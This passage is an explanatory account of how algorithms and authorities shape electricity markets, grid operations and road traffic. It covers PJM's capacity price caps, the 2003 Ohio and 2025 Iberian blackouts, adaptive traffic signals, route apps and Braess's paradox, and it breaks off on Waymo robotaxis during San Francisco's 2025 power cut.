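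forecast peak demand × (1 + reserve margin) × average rating.

For the year starting in June 2028, this is about 166,000 × 1.20 × 0.783, or 156,000 MW.

PJM then draws a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each quantity of capacity. The price falls as capacity becomes more plentiful, and the height of the curve depends on the estimated cost of building a new gas turbine. An optimiser selects the cheapest set of offers that meets the local requirements, and the price is roughly where the offers cross the curve.

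In a simplified example, the curve starts at $500 per megawatt per day for 98,000 MW and falls by $50 for each extra 1,000 MW. Owners offer 100,000 MW, all at low prices. The price is 500 − 2 × 50 = $400, and customers pay $40 million a day. If PJM lowers its demand forecast and the curve moves 3,000 MW to the left, the price falls to 500 − 5 × 50 = $250, and customers pay $25 million a day for the same power stations. Lowering the forecast by about 3 per cent cuts the cost by more than a third.

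### The jump in prices and the governor's complaint

In the July 2024 auction, for the year starting in June 2025, the price rose more than ninefold, from $28.92 to $269.92. The total value of the capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Demand was growing and old stations were closing, but PJM's own rules also contributed, because a new rating method reduced the amount of capacity that existing stations could sell.

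PJM had also left out some stations that it was already paying to stay open. Utility Dive reported that an organisation of state regulators estimated that leaving out two of them would add about $14.5 billion to the cost of the next auction, nearly as much as the entire previous auction had cost. Utility Dive also reported that FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities in the region, expected its customers' bills to rise by 11 to 20 per cent.

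Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has no authority over PJM's auction. In December 2024 he filed a complaint with FERC, asking it to lower the maximum price. A month later he and PJM agreed on a maximum of about $325 and a minimum of about $175 for the next two auctions. FERC approved the limits in April 2025, less than four months after the complaint.

The price has been at the maximum in every auction since, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). PJM also simulated what would have happened without the limits:

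| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Simulated price without the limits | Price × capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | no limits applied | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | no limits applied | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion |

The simulated prices are for most of the region, and a few areas would have paid more. In the first auction with limits, the reduction was about $3.2 billion, according to Particle News' *Watchdog Says Data Centers Drove PJM Capacity Price Surge*. For the year starting in 2028, PJM simulated a reduction of $13.3 billion. Customers did not save all of this, because some utilities own power stations or had already agreed prices with station owners.

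The simulated price of $554.72 isn't an unregulated market price either. PJM had worked with Pennsylvania's utility commission on a new demand curve that would stop at about $550, so without Shapiro's limit, the price would have risen to roughly the top of that curve, which officials had also drawn.

### The shortage of 2026

PJM's limits on capacity market prices were meant to cover two auctions and now cover four. In January 2026 the Trump administration and 13 governors pressed PJM to protect consumers, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*. PJM's board decided in February to extend the limits, S&P Global (2026) reports. In April FERC accepted the extension as a temporary measure while PJM considers larger reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

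In July 2026 the auction fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed, after a shortfall of about 6,500 MW in the previous auction. These were the first region-wide shortfalls in PJM's history. PJM (2026) says the latest shortfall does not necessarily mean blackouts, but that PJM would have to run the grid with reserves of 14.7 per cent instead of 20.

PJM has tried to deal with the shortage outside the regular auction. In August it asked FERC to approve a separate "backstop" auction for more capacity (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). It also wanted to connect new data centres on condition that it could cut their power first in a shortage. FERC rejected that plan in October, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*).

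### Should governments limit the price?

Many economists would expect a price limit to make a shortage worse. A high price encourages companies to build power stations and keep old ones open, and it pays large customers to use less. Stations that run for only a few hours a year may need price spikes to cover their fixed costs, as Italy's regulator argued in the European case. Investors who expect a government to limit high prices also have less reason to build. One market observer told Utility Dive in July 2026 that PJM was heading for an "intervention doom loop", in which each intervention creates the need for another.

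This argument depends on someone being able to respond to the price. PJM usually holds its auction three years or more before the capacity year begins, but it held the July 2026 auction only about 23 months before, too late to start most new power stations. In PJM's simulation, removing the limits would have added $13.3 billion to the total and brought in only 77 MW more capacity. PJM cautions that it doesn't know what owners would have offered if the limits had never existed. Even so, the result resembles the outcome ACER feared in Europe, with consumers paying far more for almost no extra supply.

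The simulation provides little evidence about power stations that companies might build for 2030 or later. PJM itself says the cap can reduce investment. The July auction brought in only 525 MW of new or expanded generation, but the short notice and a backlog of applications to connect to the grid would also have kept new stations out, so the result can't show whether the cap reduced investment. The limits seem easier to defend as a way to avoid a large transfer of money over a year or two than as a lasting policy.

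The auction may also be a poor way to fund new power stations, however high the price. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM said in May 2026 that its current auction design could not secure enough capacity, partly because it fixes the price for only one year. A company that builds a power station has to recover its costs over decades. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Greene and Willey (2026) also blame overreliance on short-term prices, but they defend competition itself. PJM has begun helping large customers sign long-term contracts with power producers, often for ten years or more.

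In Texas, the economic argument for high prices was also an argument for intervening. The formula did not account for a severe shortage, so the market monitor supported the commission's order to correct it manually. By the same logic, the monitor wanted the price to come down when the shortage ended, but nobody removed the correction in time.

### Ceilings and inputs

None of these authorities had to understand the solver, just as no one has to understand it to set a carbon charge. The Texas commission had ERCOT add a missing number, the European ministers kept an existing limit, and Shapiro negotiated a new limit.

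A price ceiling applies whether the price is high because of a real shortage or a mistake in the rules. Correcting a mistake requires finding it first. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe spending six months reconstructing PJM's reliability model, which they call a "black box". They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells access to the reconstructed model, so it benefits from the claim, but a governor or state regulator would have to do similar work to check either the firm's figures or PJM's.

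The demand forecast is easier to challenge, and it has a large effect on the price. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Many of those data centres do not exist yet, and some may never open. PJM is introducing stricter checks on such projects for its next forecast, which it usually completes in February. In August the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, pointed to the new checks in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) and asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in the next auction.

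PJM planned to hold that auction in December, before the new forecast. Howland (2026) reported on 19 November, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, that the market monitor and consumer advocates from several states wanted PJM to wait until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They said that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten grid reliability. The auction is the last one that the current price limits cover.

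## Two blackouts: what operators could not see or could not do in time

Public authorities in Texas, Europe and Pennsylvania had hours or months to change a price. Control room operators may have minutes to prevent a blackout, and sometimes only seconds. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, operators had about an hour but did not know their grid was failing. In Spain on 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large disconnection, too fast for anyone to intervene.

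### Alarms and state estimators

A regional grid produces more readings than anyone can watch, so alarm software checks them and alerts operators when a switch opens or a line carries too much power. Operators take a lack of alerts as a sign that the grid is healthy, which is reasonable only while the software works.

A state estimator deals with readings that are incomplete or slightly wrong. It combines them with a model of how the lines connect and finds the voltages and flows that fit best, usually by minimising

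Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ(x))².

Here x is the state of the grid, zᵢ is a meter's reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should show if the grid is in state x, and wᵢ is larger for more reliable meters. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters show 100 MW coming in, and 62 and 41 MW going out. These readings can't all be right. If the meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 101 MW in, and 61 and 40 MW out.

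The estimate then goes into a contingency analysis, which removes one line or power station at a time from the model and checks whether the remaining equipment would overload. Engineers call a grid "N-1 secure" if it can survive any one such loss. But if the model shows a line in service when it is out, the estimator may find no flows that fit the readings, and the contingency analysis has no reliable starting point.

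### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO watched for problems across a wider region. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon:

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | A line is out of service, but MISO's model shows it working | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
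| 13:31 | A 597 MW generator on Lake Erie shuts down | FirstEnergy runs no contingency analysis |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's main lines are still working | FirstEnergy's alarms fail |
| 15:05 | A first main line touches a tree and disconnects | Nobody at FirstEnergy or MISO notices |
| 15:32 | A second main line touches a tree and disconnects | MISO sees an overload and calls FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | A third does the same | FirstEnergy's staff begin to suspect their computers |
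| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects | MISO's tools have been fully working again for two minutes |
| 16:13 | Tens of millions of people have no power | |

MISO's trouble began when an analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes so he could correct the model. He made the correction but forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because the model did not show that another line had disconnected. A MISO operator mistakenly said that line was in service, and it took a call to PJM to establish that it was not.

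At FirstEnergy, the alarm program got stuck on a single event, and new readings piled up behind it. The company had no separate alarm to report this failure. The computer running the program failed at 14:41, and its programs, including the stuck one, moved automatically to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main computer and saw all its programs running, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not check with the control room, where nobody had yet realised that the alarms were out.

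FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and to the neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP). AEP telephoned at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had seen no alarm. This was an example of automation bias, because he treated the lack of an alarm as evidence against a correct report when the alarm system was broken. FirstEnergy also had a state estimator and probably a working contingency analysis, but nobody consulted the analysis that afternoon.

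Other warnings were harder to interpret. An operator at a nuclear station called three times about voltage swings. A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but reported the wrong line. FirstEnergy's staff sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers had told them, so no one person had enough evidence to interpret the warnings. At 15:42 one of them finally told the technicians, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

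### The last chance to stop the cascade

FirstEnergy could have deliberately disconnected some customers, which engineers call load shedding. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand at the time and less than 3 per cent of the load the region eventually lost.

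The report is less clear about how long this option lasted. One part says that even a large cut might have been too late by 15:46, while another treats the failure of Sammis–Star at 16:05:57 as the deadline. The later deadline comes from modelling the electrical system, but a real cut would have taken time because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely and had to send people out to operate most of the switches. To cut 1,500 MW by 16:05, it would probably have had to start well before its staff understood what was happening.

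Industry rules gave a utility 30 minutes to make its grid N-1 secure again after losing a line. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so even a utility with working alarms could still have been within the rules, although its staff would have known that the grid was in danger.

Sammis–Star did not touch a tree. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, measured the ratio

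Z = V / I,

where V is the voltage and I is the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls. Heavy demand on a weak grid can have the same effect. With voltage at 90.8 per cent of normal and current at 120 per cent of the line's rating, Z is 0.908 / 1.2, or about 76 per cent of its value at normal voltage and full rated current. The relay was following its settings correctly, but there was no short circuit.

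Power then moved to other lines, whose relays reacted in the same way. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand and affected an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

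### From voluntary to mandatory standards

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, had written reliability rules but could not enforce them. It found seven violations by FirstEnergy and MISO connected with the blackout. But following the rules would not have been enough, because NERC had no rule on how far trees must be from power lines. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry.

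The task force's first recommendation was mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Congress was already considering such a law, and passed it in August 2005 as part of the Energy Policy Act. Under the Act, FERC chose NERC to write and enforce the standards. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it doesn't write the standards itself. The first mandatory standards, which included rules for keeping trees away from major lines, took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

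Congress had turned industry advice into rules that a public authority could enforce, without taking over the control rooms. But operators still lacked an adequate real-time view of the grid around them in September 2011, federal investigators found, when a blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and northern Mexico. Large blackouts are too rare for a simple count to show how much the law helped.

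### Why Spain's voltage rose

The 2025 blackout began when voltage rose too high. Voltage can rise in one part of a grid even while total supply matches demand, so the usual scheduling of power stations is not enough to control it.

It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A high-voltage line does both. Its net production is roughly

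bV² − xI²,

where b and x depend on the line. Suppose a line produces 60 megavars and, at full current, absorbs 80. At half the current it absorbs only a quarter as much, or 20, so it changes from absorbing 20 megavars overall to producing 40. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

A panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause, but described several ways of holding voltage down that were weak or slow in Spain.

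Solar and wind plants usually absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. At a ratio of 0.2, a plant producing 500 MW absorbs 100 megavars. If it cuts its output to 300 MW, it absorbs only 60, whatever the voltage is doing. A plant that controls voltage follows a different rule, such as

Q = k(V − V₀),

where Q is the reactive power it absorbs and V₀ is the target voltage. With k at 10 megavars per kilovolt and a target of 415 kV, it would absorb 100 megavars at 425 kV and 200 at 435 kV. Renewable energy associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy that the law did not allow their members' plants to control voltage at the time.

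Spain relied on conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, for this job. The rules set how much reactive power these plants had to absorb or produce, but required them to comply only 75 per cent of the time and did not specify how quickly they had to respond. A plant that missed the target faced no financial consequence. According to the panel, some plants fell short, though some of these may have had exemptions.

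Staff at Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, could also manually connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the European grid, and staff disconnected some reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings. French and Spanish operators then calmed the swings with an agreed procedure, but this also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

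Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, only about 5 kV below the level at which power plants could disconnect to protect themselves. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV.

### Twenty-four seconds

At 12:32:57 about 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada, after a transformer serving a power plant shut down. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more across several provinces a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. Each loss also reduced the load on some lines, so the voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected. Some small rooftop solar systems also switched themselves off.

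By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later relays had cut the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding began, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers helps to restore the frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation reports lost demand of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Portugal's transmission network was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest.

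Some plants may have disconnected too early. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports a voltage of 435.4 kV on the main network when the first of the two Badajoz sites disconnected, barely above Spain's normal limit. The disconnection itself may have distorted that reading, and voltage inside a plant's own network can be higher than on the main grid. But the ENTSO-E panel found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

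### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica and the generating companies each emphasise the other's part in the failure. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that a series of events had gone far beyond the N-1 standard, and blamed conventional plants for not controlling voltage as required. Aelec, which represents large electricity companies, replied that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of generation from synchronous generators, the large spinning machines in conventional plants (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

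The findings of the Spanish government's committee of inquiry included insufficient voltage control, planning failures and premature disconnections, according to Giorgi's *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (2025). Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to control voltage that day, but it did not find a replacement for one that became unavailable the evening before. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reports that the committee ruled out a cyberattack, and that the minister responsible, Sara Aagesen, thought earlier action on voltage could have prevented the collapse.

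Both sides also held evidence that outsiders needed. Red Eléctrica used its own records as well as data from other companies. Aelec's members, which owned about 45 per cent of generating capacity and 78 per cent of local distribution networks, supplied data for a separate study, *Análisis de los acontecimientos que condujeron al cero eléctrico* (García, Riera and colleagues, 2025). The European panel was more independent, but according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* it included an engineer from Red Eléctrica and three people from the Spanish regulator, and nobody from the generating companies. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

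That job falls to the regulator, the CNMC, which has opened cases against both sides. In October 2026 it expected to finish about fifty cases by March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists three cases classed as very serious, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the utility Iberdrola. The regulator had calculated the first proposed fines by early December. They are for minor violations and cannot exceed €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

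The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes how the blackout also revived an argument about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear stations. The panel's findings give critics of renewables some support, since solar and wind plants did not react to the voltage and some changed their output quickly. But the rules called for the fixed-ratio setting, and modern solar and wind plants can control voltage if their owners have the right equipment and permission to use it.

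### Changing the rules

Spain's procedure for voltage control dated from 2000, when the country had far less wind power and almost no solar. On 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, the authorities changed it to let renewable plants take part, but the plants first had to adapt their equipment and pass tests. In the meantime, Red Eléctrica ran more gas-fired plants than the market had scheduled, which helped control the voltage but cost customers more.

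The European panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to the causes of the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). They cover voltage limits, faster voltage control and the settings that disconnect plants, and they rely on existing technology. CNMC (2026) also proposed technical, operating and legal changes in March 2026. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restarting the grid.

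### Would faster automation have helped?

With working alarms, FirstEnergy's staff would have had time to ask for help, change the output of power stations and prepare to cut demand before the 2003 cascade began. Once it began, people could do little. Better screens would also have made little difference in Spain after 12:32:57, because by then the outcome depended on voltage limits, relay settings and rules about reactive power that people had chosen months or years earlier. But Spain's operators had also made important decisions that morning and the day before, including which plants to run and when to disconnect reactors.

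Faster automation would probably have prevented or limited both blackouts. In Ohio, relays could have disconnected customers in stages as the voltage fell, without waiting for an alarm or a decision. The task force thought an automatic cut of 1,500 MW before Sammis–Star failed might have prevented the cascade. In Spain, solar and wind plants could have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, and automatic switches could have connected the remaining reactors. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the causes.

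Other automatic equipment acted too readily. In 2003 relays responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits, which spread the cascade and left staff less time to react. Some generators also shut down before load shedding could bring supply and demand back into balance. In 2025 each plant that disconnected made the next more likely to disconnect. This resembles AT&T's failure in 1990, when switches that reset to protect themselves kept disabling neighbouring switches.

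Setting plants to stay connected longer would give the grid more time to recover, but excessive voltage can destroy expensive equipment. An owner who chooses a cautious setting protects the plant and pays only a small part of the cost of a blackout. Owners who choose their own settings will therefore tend to disconnect too early, which is a good reason for regulators to set the limits and check that plants follow them.

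## Road traffic: signals, route apps and driverless cars

A blackout also switches off traffic signals, leaving drivers to work out who goes first. On an ordinary day, algorithms control the signals, choose many drivers' routes and, in some American cities, drive taxis. City authorities run the signals and technology companies run the navigation apps, and no single control room oversees the signals, apps and driverless taxis together.

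### From police officers to timed plans

Police officers once directed traffic at busy junctions by hand. When Cleveland, Ohio, installed electric signals in 1914, an officer in a booth still worked the switch. He could hold everyone back for a fire engine or give more time to a road with a long queue. Timers replaced most of these officers from the 1920s. A timed signal gives each road a fixed number of seconds whether or not anyone is waiting.

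In the early 1960s cities began to connect their traffic signals to central computers, which timed neighbouring junctions so that cars leaving one green light would reach the next while it was also green. Engineers prepared separate timing plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and events such as football matches. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) point out in *SCOOT* that the plans relied on traffic counts that were often months or years old, and that engineers could not foresee accidents when preparing the plans.

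### How SCOOT and SCATS divide green time

The British government's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on a more responsive system, SCOOT, in 1973. Loops of wire under the road detect vehicles as they enter a street, well before they reach the next signal. A computer combines these readings with the usual driving time along the street and the current colour of the light to estimate how many vehicles are waiting. It then tests small changes in a model of the traffic and makes the ones that help. SCOOT is an optimiser, and it adjusts:

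- the split, meaning each road's share of the green time, just before every change of the lights;
- the offset, meaning the start of one junction's cycle relative to its neighbours', once per cycle;
- the cycle time, meaning the length of a full round of greens, at intervals of at least two and a half minutes.

The split depends on how full each approach is, measured as the arriving traffic divided by the most that its green time could let through. Suppose 900 vehicles an hour use a main road and 300 use a side street, and either road could pass 1,800 an hour if its light were always green. In a 90-second cycle, 10 seconds go on changing the lights, which leaves 80 seconds of green. If the main road gets g seconds, the two roads are this full:

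- main road: (900 × 90) / (1,800 × g) = 45/g
- side street: (300 × 90) / (1,800 × (80 − g)) = 15/(80 − g)

SCOOT is designed to make the larger of these figures as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal. That gives the main road 60 seconds and the side street 20, making both 75 per cent full. SCOOT moves towards this split a few seconds at a time, so one bad decision or faulty detector does little harm.

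It also shortens the cycle until the busiest junction in the area is about 90 per cent full, within limits that engineers set. If this junction is the busiest, the cycle falls to about 39 seconds, and the side street gets about 7 of them.

SCATS, which engineers in Sydney developed in the 1970s, has its detectors at the stop line. They show how much of each green light the traffic used, but not how long the queue is. Suppose a light is green for 40 seconds, 16 vehicles cross, and the detector is empty for 21 seconds. Even closely spaced vehicles leave gaps of about 1 second, so 16 of those seconds were unavoidable and 5 were wasted. The traffic used 35 of the 40 seconds, or 87.5 per cent. Engineers prepare a set of splits, or ways to divide the green time between approaches, and SCATS picks the one that should keep the highest percentage on any approach as low as possible.

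Hunt and colleagues estimate that a SCOOT network of 50 junctions makes about 6,000 split decisions an hour, two-thirds of which leave the timing unchanged. Nobody could approve each one, but engineers can still switch off any of the three adjustments at a particular junction.

The researchers tested the system by timing specially equipped cars on fixed routes. Across 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, vehicles lost about 12 per cent less time than under up-to-date fixed plans. ITS International reports a similar reduction of 12.84 per cent for 600 junctions in London. The developer, TRL Software, says on its page *SCOOT®* that more than 350 towns and cities use the system and that the latest version adds AI that predicts congestion.

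### Whose delay counts

PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control*, from the world road association, describes SCOOT's objective as minimising a performance index, typically

Σ (average queue + k × number of stops),

added up over the streets in the network, where k is the weight that engineers give to stops. Both terms count vehicles. If every vehicle met only green lights, the index would be zero, however long people had been standing at the kerb.

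The original calculation includes pedestrians as a constraint. In the example, people cross the main road while the side street has its green light. A road 14 metres wide takes about 12 seconds to cross at a normal walking pace, but the optimiser had cut that green light to 7. If an engineer sets a minimum of 12 seconds, the cycle has to grow from 39 to about 50 seconds to keep the main road 90 per cent full, and drivers wait longer. Without that minimum, the index would not show that most people could no longer cross in time. The developer later added a function that adjusts the length of the green man to the number of pedestrians, according to TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History*.

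A bus carrying 40 people also counts as one vehicle. Suppose a longer green light would save that bus 50 seconds but delay 12 cars, carrying 15 people, by 10 seconds each. Counted by vehicle, the change saves 50 seconds and adds 120, so it looks like a bad idea. If every person counts equally, it saves 2,000 seconds and adds 150. Engineers can give buses priority in such systems, but somebody has to decide to do it.

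Side streets do better than this, because the split calculation protects whichever approach is fullest. But it can only protect approaches that have detectors, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that detectors may not be worth installing where traffic is always light.

Some cities have changed these priorities. In 2021 Transport for London reversed the default at 18 crossings, so that pedestrians have a green light until a vehicle approaches. It reported that pedestrians waited less and traffic hardly slowed.

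Two American cities have made slowing drivers down a higher priority than reducing delay, using a fixed rule instead of new weights in an optimiser. On some streets in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Portland, Oregon, the signals stay red until a vehicle approaches, and sensors turn them green much sooner for drivers who keep to the speed limit. A system that minimised delay would give a lone speeding driver a green light late at night. ABC News' *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (2026) reports that the average speed at Portland's first test junction fell from 39 miles an hour to the limit of 30. Albuquerque credits the scheme with a dramatic fall in crashes, but it also put three speed cameras nearby, so the signals may explain only part of the fall. A drivers' association doubts that people will work out why they keep meeting red lights. The researcher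 assessing Portland's system wants to check that it doesn't lead more drivers to run them.

### Google's Green Light

Most signals still run on fixed plans, which someone has to keep up to date. Google offers cities a free service, Green Light, to help with this. It uses the movements of Google Maps users to infer how a junction's signals are timed and how often drivers stop there. An AI system then suggests changes, such as a few more seconds of green for one road.

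The city's traffic engineers review each suggestion from Google's system and accept or reject it, according to Google Research's *Green Light*. They enter accepted timings with their existing tools, which can take as little as five minutes. This is level 4 on the Sheridan scale, because the system recommends and a person acts. In Kolkata the police do this job, and they had applied suggestions at 13 junctions by the time their commissioner endorsed the service. Google (2025) reported that in May 2025 the service was live in 18 cities and covered 114 junctions in Boston.

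Google cites "up to" 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions at junctions. According to the footnotes to *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the first figure comes from the company's own comparison of traffic before and after timing changes in 2022 and 2023. This comparison can't separate the effect of the new timings from other causes, such as a school holiday or nearby roadworks. The emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle.

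Neither figure measures how long pedestrians wait, so an engineer who approves a suggestion because it reduces stops may also be approving a longer wait at the crossing, unless the city checks for that itself.

### Route apps as traffic managers

Navigation apps affect the same streets without any engineer's approval. Apps such as Google Maps and Waze, which Google bought in 2013, treat the road map as a network in which every stretch has a travel time. Users' phones supply current speeds, and trained models predict how those speeds will change during the trip. An optimiser then finds the fastest route for each driver.

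Drivers used to choose their own routes from habit, radio reports and road signs. Many gradually began always following a route app's advice, though no city had ordered the change. Cities had built their road networks on the assumption that strangers would stay on the main roads because they didn't know the side streets, but the apps' maps include those streets.

A route app also has a different objective from a traffic engineer's. SCOOT adds up the queues on many streets, while a route app minimises one driver's time and leaves out the delay that driver causes everyone else. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that when each driver takes the route that is fastest for them, everybody's journey can take longer.

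Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning. The northern route starts on a narrow road and ends on a wide one, and the southern route starts on a wide road and ends on a narrow one. A wide road takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. A narrow road takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The drivers divide evenly between the routes, and each trip takes

2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

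Now a free shortcut opens between the far end of the northern narrow road and the near end of the southern one, and it takes practically no time to drive. The first person to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. When all 4,000 drivers take the shortcut, each trip takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

No driver has a reason to go back, because a trip using either wide road would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so an app would correctly recommend against switching.

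| Situation | Drivers using the shortcut | Length of trip |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut closed | 0 | 65 minutes |
| Shortcut open, every driver takes the fastest route | 4,000 | 80 minutes |
| Shortcut open, a planner minimises total time | 500 | 45 minutes for those 500, 67.5 for the rest |

The planner in the last row cuts the average trip to 64.7 minutes, slightly better than closing the road. But 3,500 people would have to accept a trip 22.5 minutes longer than the other drivers', and an app that gave them this advice would soon lose them to a competitor. A toll on the shortcut, set at what drivers would pay to save 22.5 minutes, would produce the same result without needing anyone's consent, much as a carbon charge changes the order in which power stations are used.

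The effect doesn't depend on apps, since drivers could discover the shortcut by trial and error. Apps help drivers find it faster and show it to people who have never been there. The numbers in Braess's example are unusually convenient, and on many real networks a new link does help.

Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications*, used a model of Los Angeles to compare drivers who knew about minor roads with drivers who did not. In the simulation, as more drivers used apps, average travel time and total distance fell, but traffic rose in the towns beside the motorways. Average travel time alone would hide the conflict the model describes between commuters, who save time, and people living along the detours, who get the noise and queues. The effect is harder to measure on real streets, because cities seldom count cars on small roads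 and the app companies hold the records of where drivers were sent.

Residents have tried to influence the apps directly. A man in Takoma Park, Maryland, reported imaginary accidents on his street to Waze, which worked until other users' data contradicted him and the service shut him out. Towns have more influence because they can legally close a street to through traffic. Navigation companies follow these closures, so once one appears on the map, their apps stop routing through traffic along that street.

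In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a borough of about 9,000 people near the George Washington Bridge to New York, closed about 60 streets to through traffic in the morning and evening peaks. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, people with business in the borough could still enter, and other drivers risked a $200 fine. A lawyer from a neighbouring town sued, and in August 2018 a state judge struck down the ordinances because Leonia had not obtained approval from New Jersey's transportation department.

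The ruling depended on which public body had the power to close the streets. The state has good reason to have a say, because Leonia's closures could push the same cars into the next town, whose residents had no vote in Leonia. But the state's approval process covers road closures, and the borough's complaint was about how a company used the roads. New Jersey did not license route apps, so no official could attach conditions to the advice they gave.

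### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, Fortune (2025) reports. Traffic signals went dark, and police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks and that the city had about 1,000 driverless taxis.

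Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs these taxis with software that relies heavily on trained models. At a dark signal, a Waymo car is supposed to stop and take turns with other traffic. Before crossing, it sometimes also requests a "confirmation check" from the company's remote staff, who respond to requests from cars in unfamiliar situations, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains.

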